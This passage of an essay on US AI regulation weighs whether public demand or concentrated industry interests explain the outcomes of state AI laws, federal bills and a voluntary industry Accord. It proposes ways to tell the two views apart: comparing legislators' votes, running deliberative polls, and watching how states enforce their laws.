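The public has won the most where people could act locally, although federal disclosure rules would have come first if governments simply followed the polls. This fits the view that public demand changes policy slowly, because local victories often come before national ones. It also fits the view that the industry gives in when it can tolerate the result, because a company that cannot build in one city can try another, while a federal power to stop a model would apply everywhere.

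On the evidence so far, public demand was blocked in Washington and partly effective elsewhere until November 2026. The election then removed one obstacle but left the president's veto in place. The state laws and the rewritten bill are better explained by the view that the system works, while the voluntary Accord and Colorado's retreat are better explained by the view that concentrated interests prevail.

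The next Congress could help show which of the two views is right. Disclosure rules and federal power to block a system are almost equally popular, but companies have much more to fear from the power to block. If Congress passes laws on both within a few years, it will look as though the government does respond to the public, but slowly. If Congress keeps passing the rules companies can tolerate and dropping the others, public support will seem to matter only where the industry doesn't mind. One failed bill would not be enough evidence, since legislators might have good reasons to distrust a president with the power to shut down a company's model.

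Researchers could also track the votes of the 41 winners whom Leading the Future supported and compare each winner with a member of the same party who had similar past views and a similar district but received no money from the fund. If 30 of the 41 opposed binding audits but only 20 of their matches did, then probably either the money influenced some votes or the fund was good at picking candidates who would have opposed audits anyway. Comparing members' votes before and after they received support would help distinguish between these explanations.

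Another useful test would be to ask people what they want after they have had time to think. A few hundred randomly chosen Americans could spend several days hearing from companies, safety researchers and people who live near data centres, then choose between actual bills. If they still wanted much stricter rules than Congress had passed, it would be hard to blame the gap on careless answers to pollsters. If most chose something like California's law, governments would already have done more of what the public wants than the polls suggest.

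Once the state laws take effect, officials will have to decide whether to penalise the first large AI company that breaks one, perhaps while the Justice Department is suing them to get the law struck down. If the company paid a fine and then changed how it tests its models, that would be good evidence that the public still has some leverage. A state might instead quietly rewrite its law to end the lawsuit, as Colorado did.
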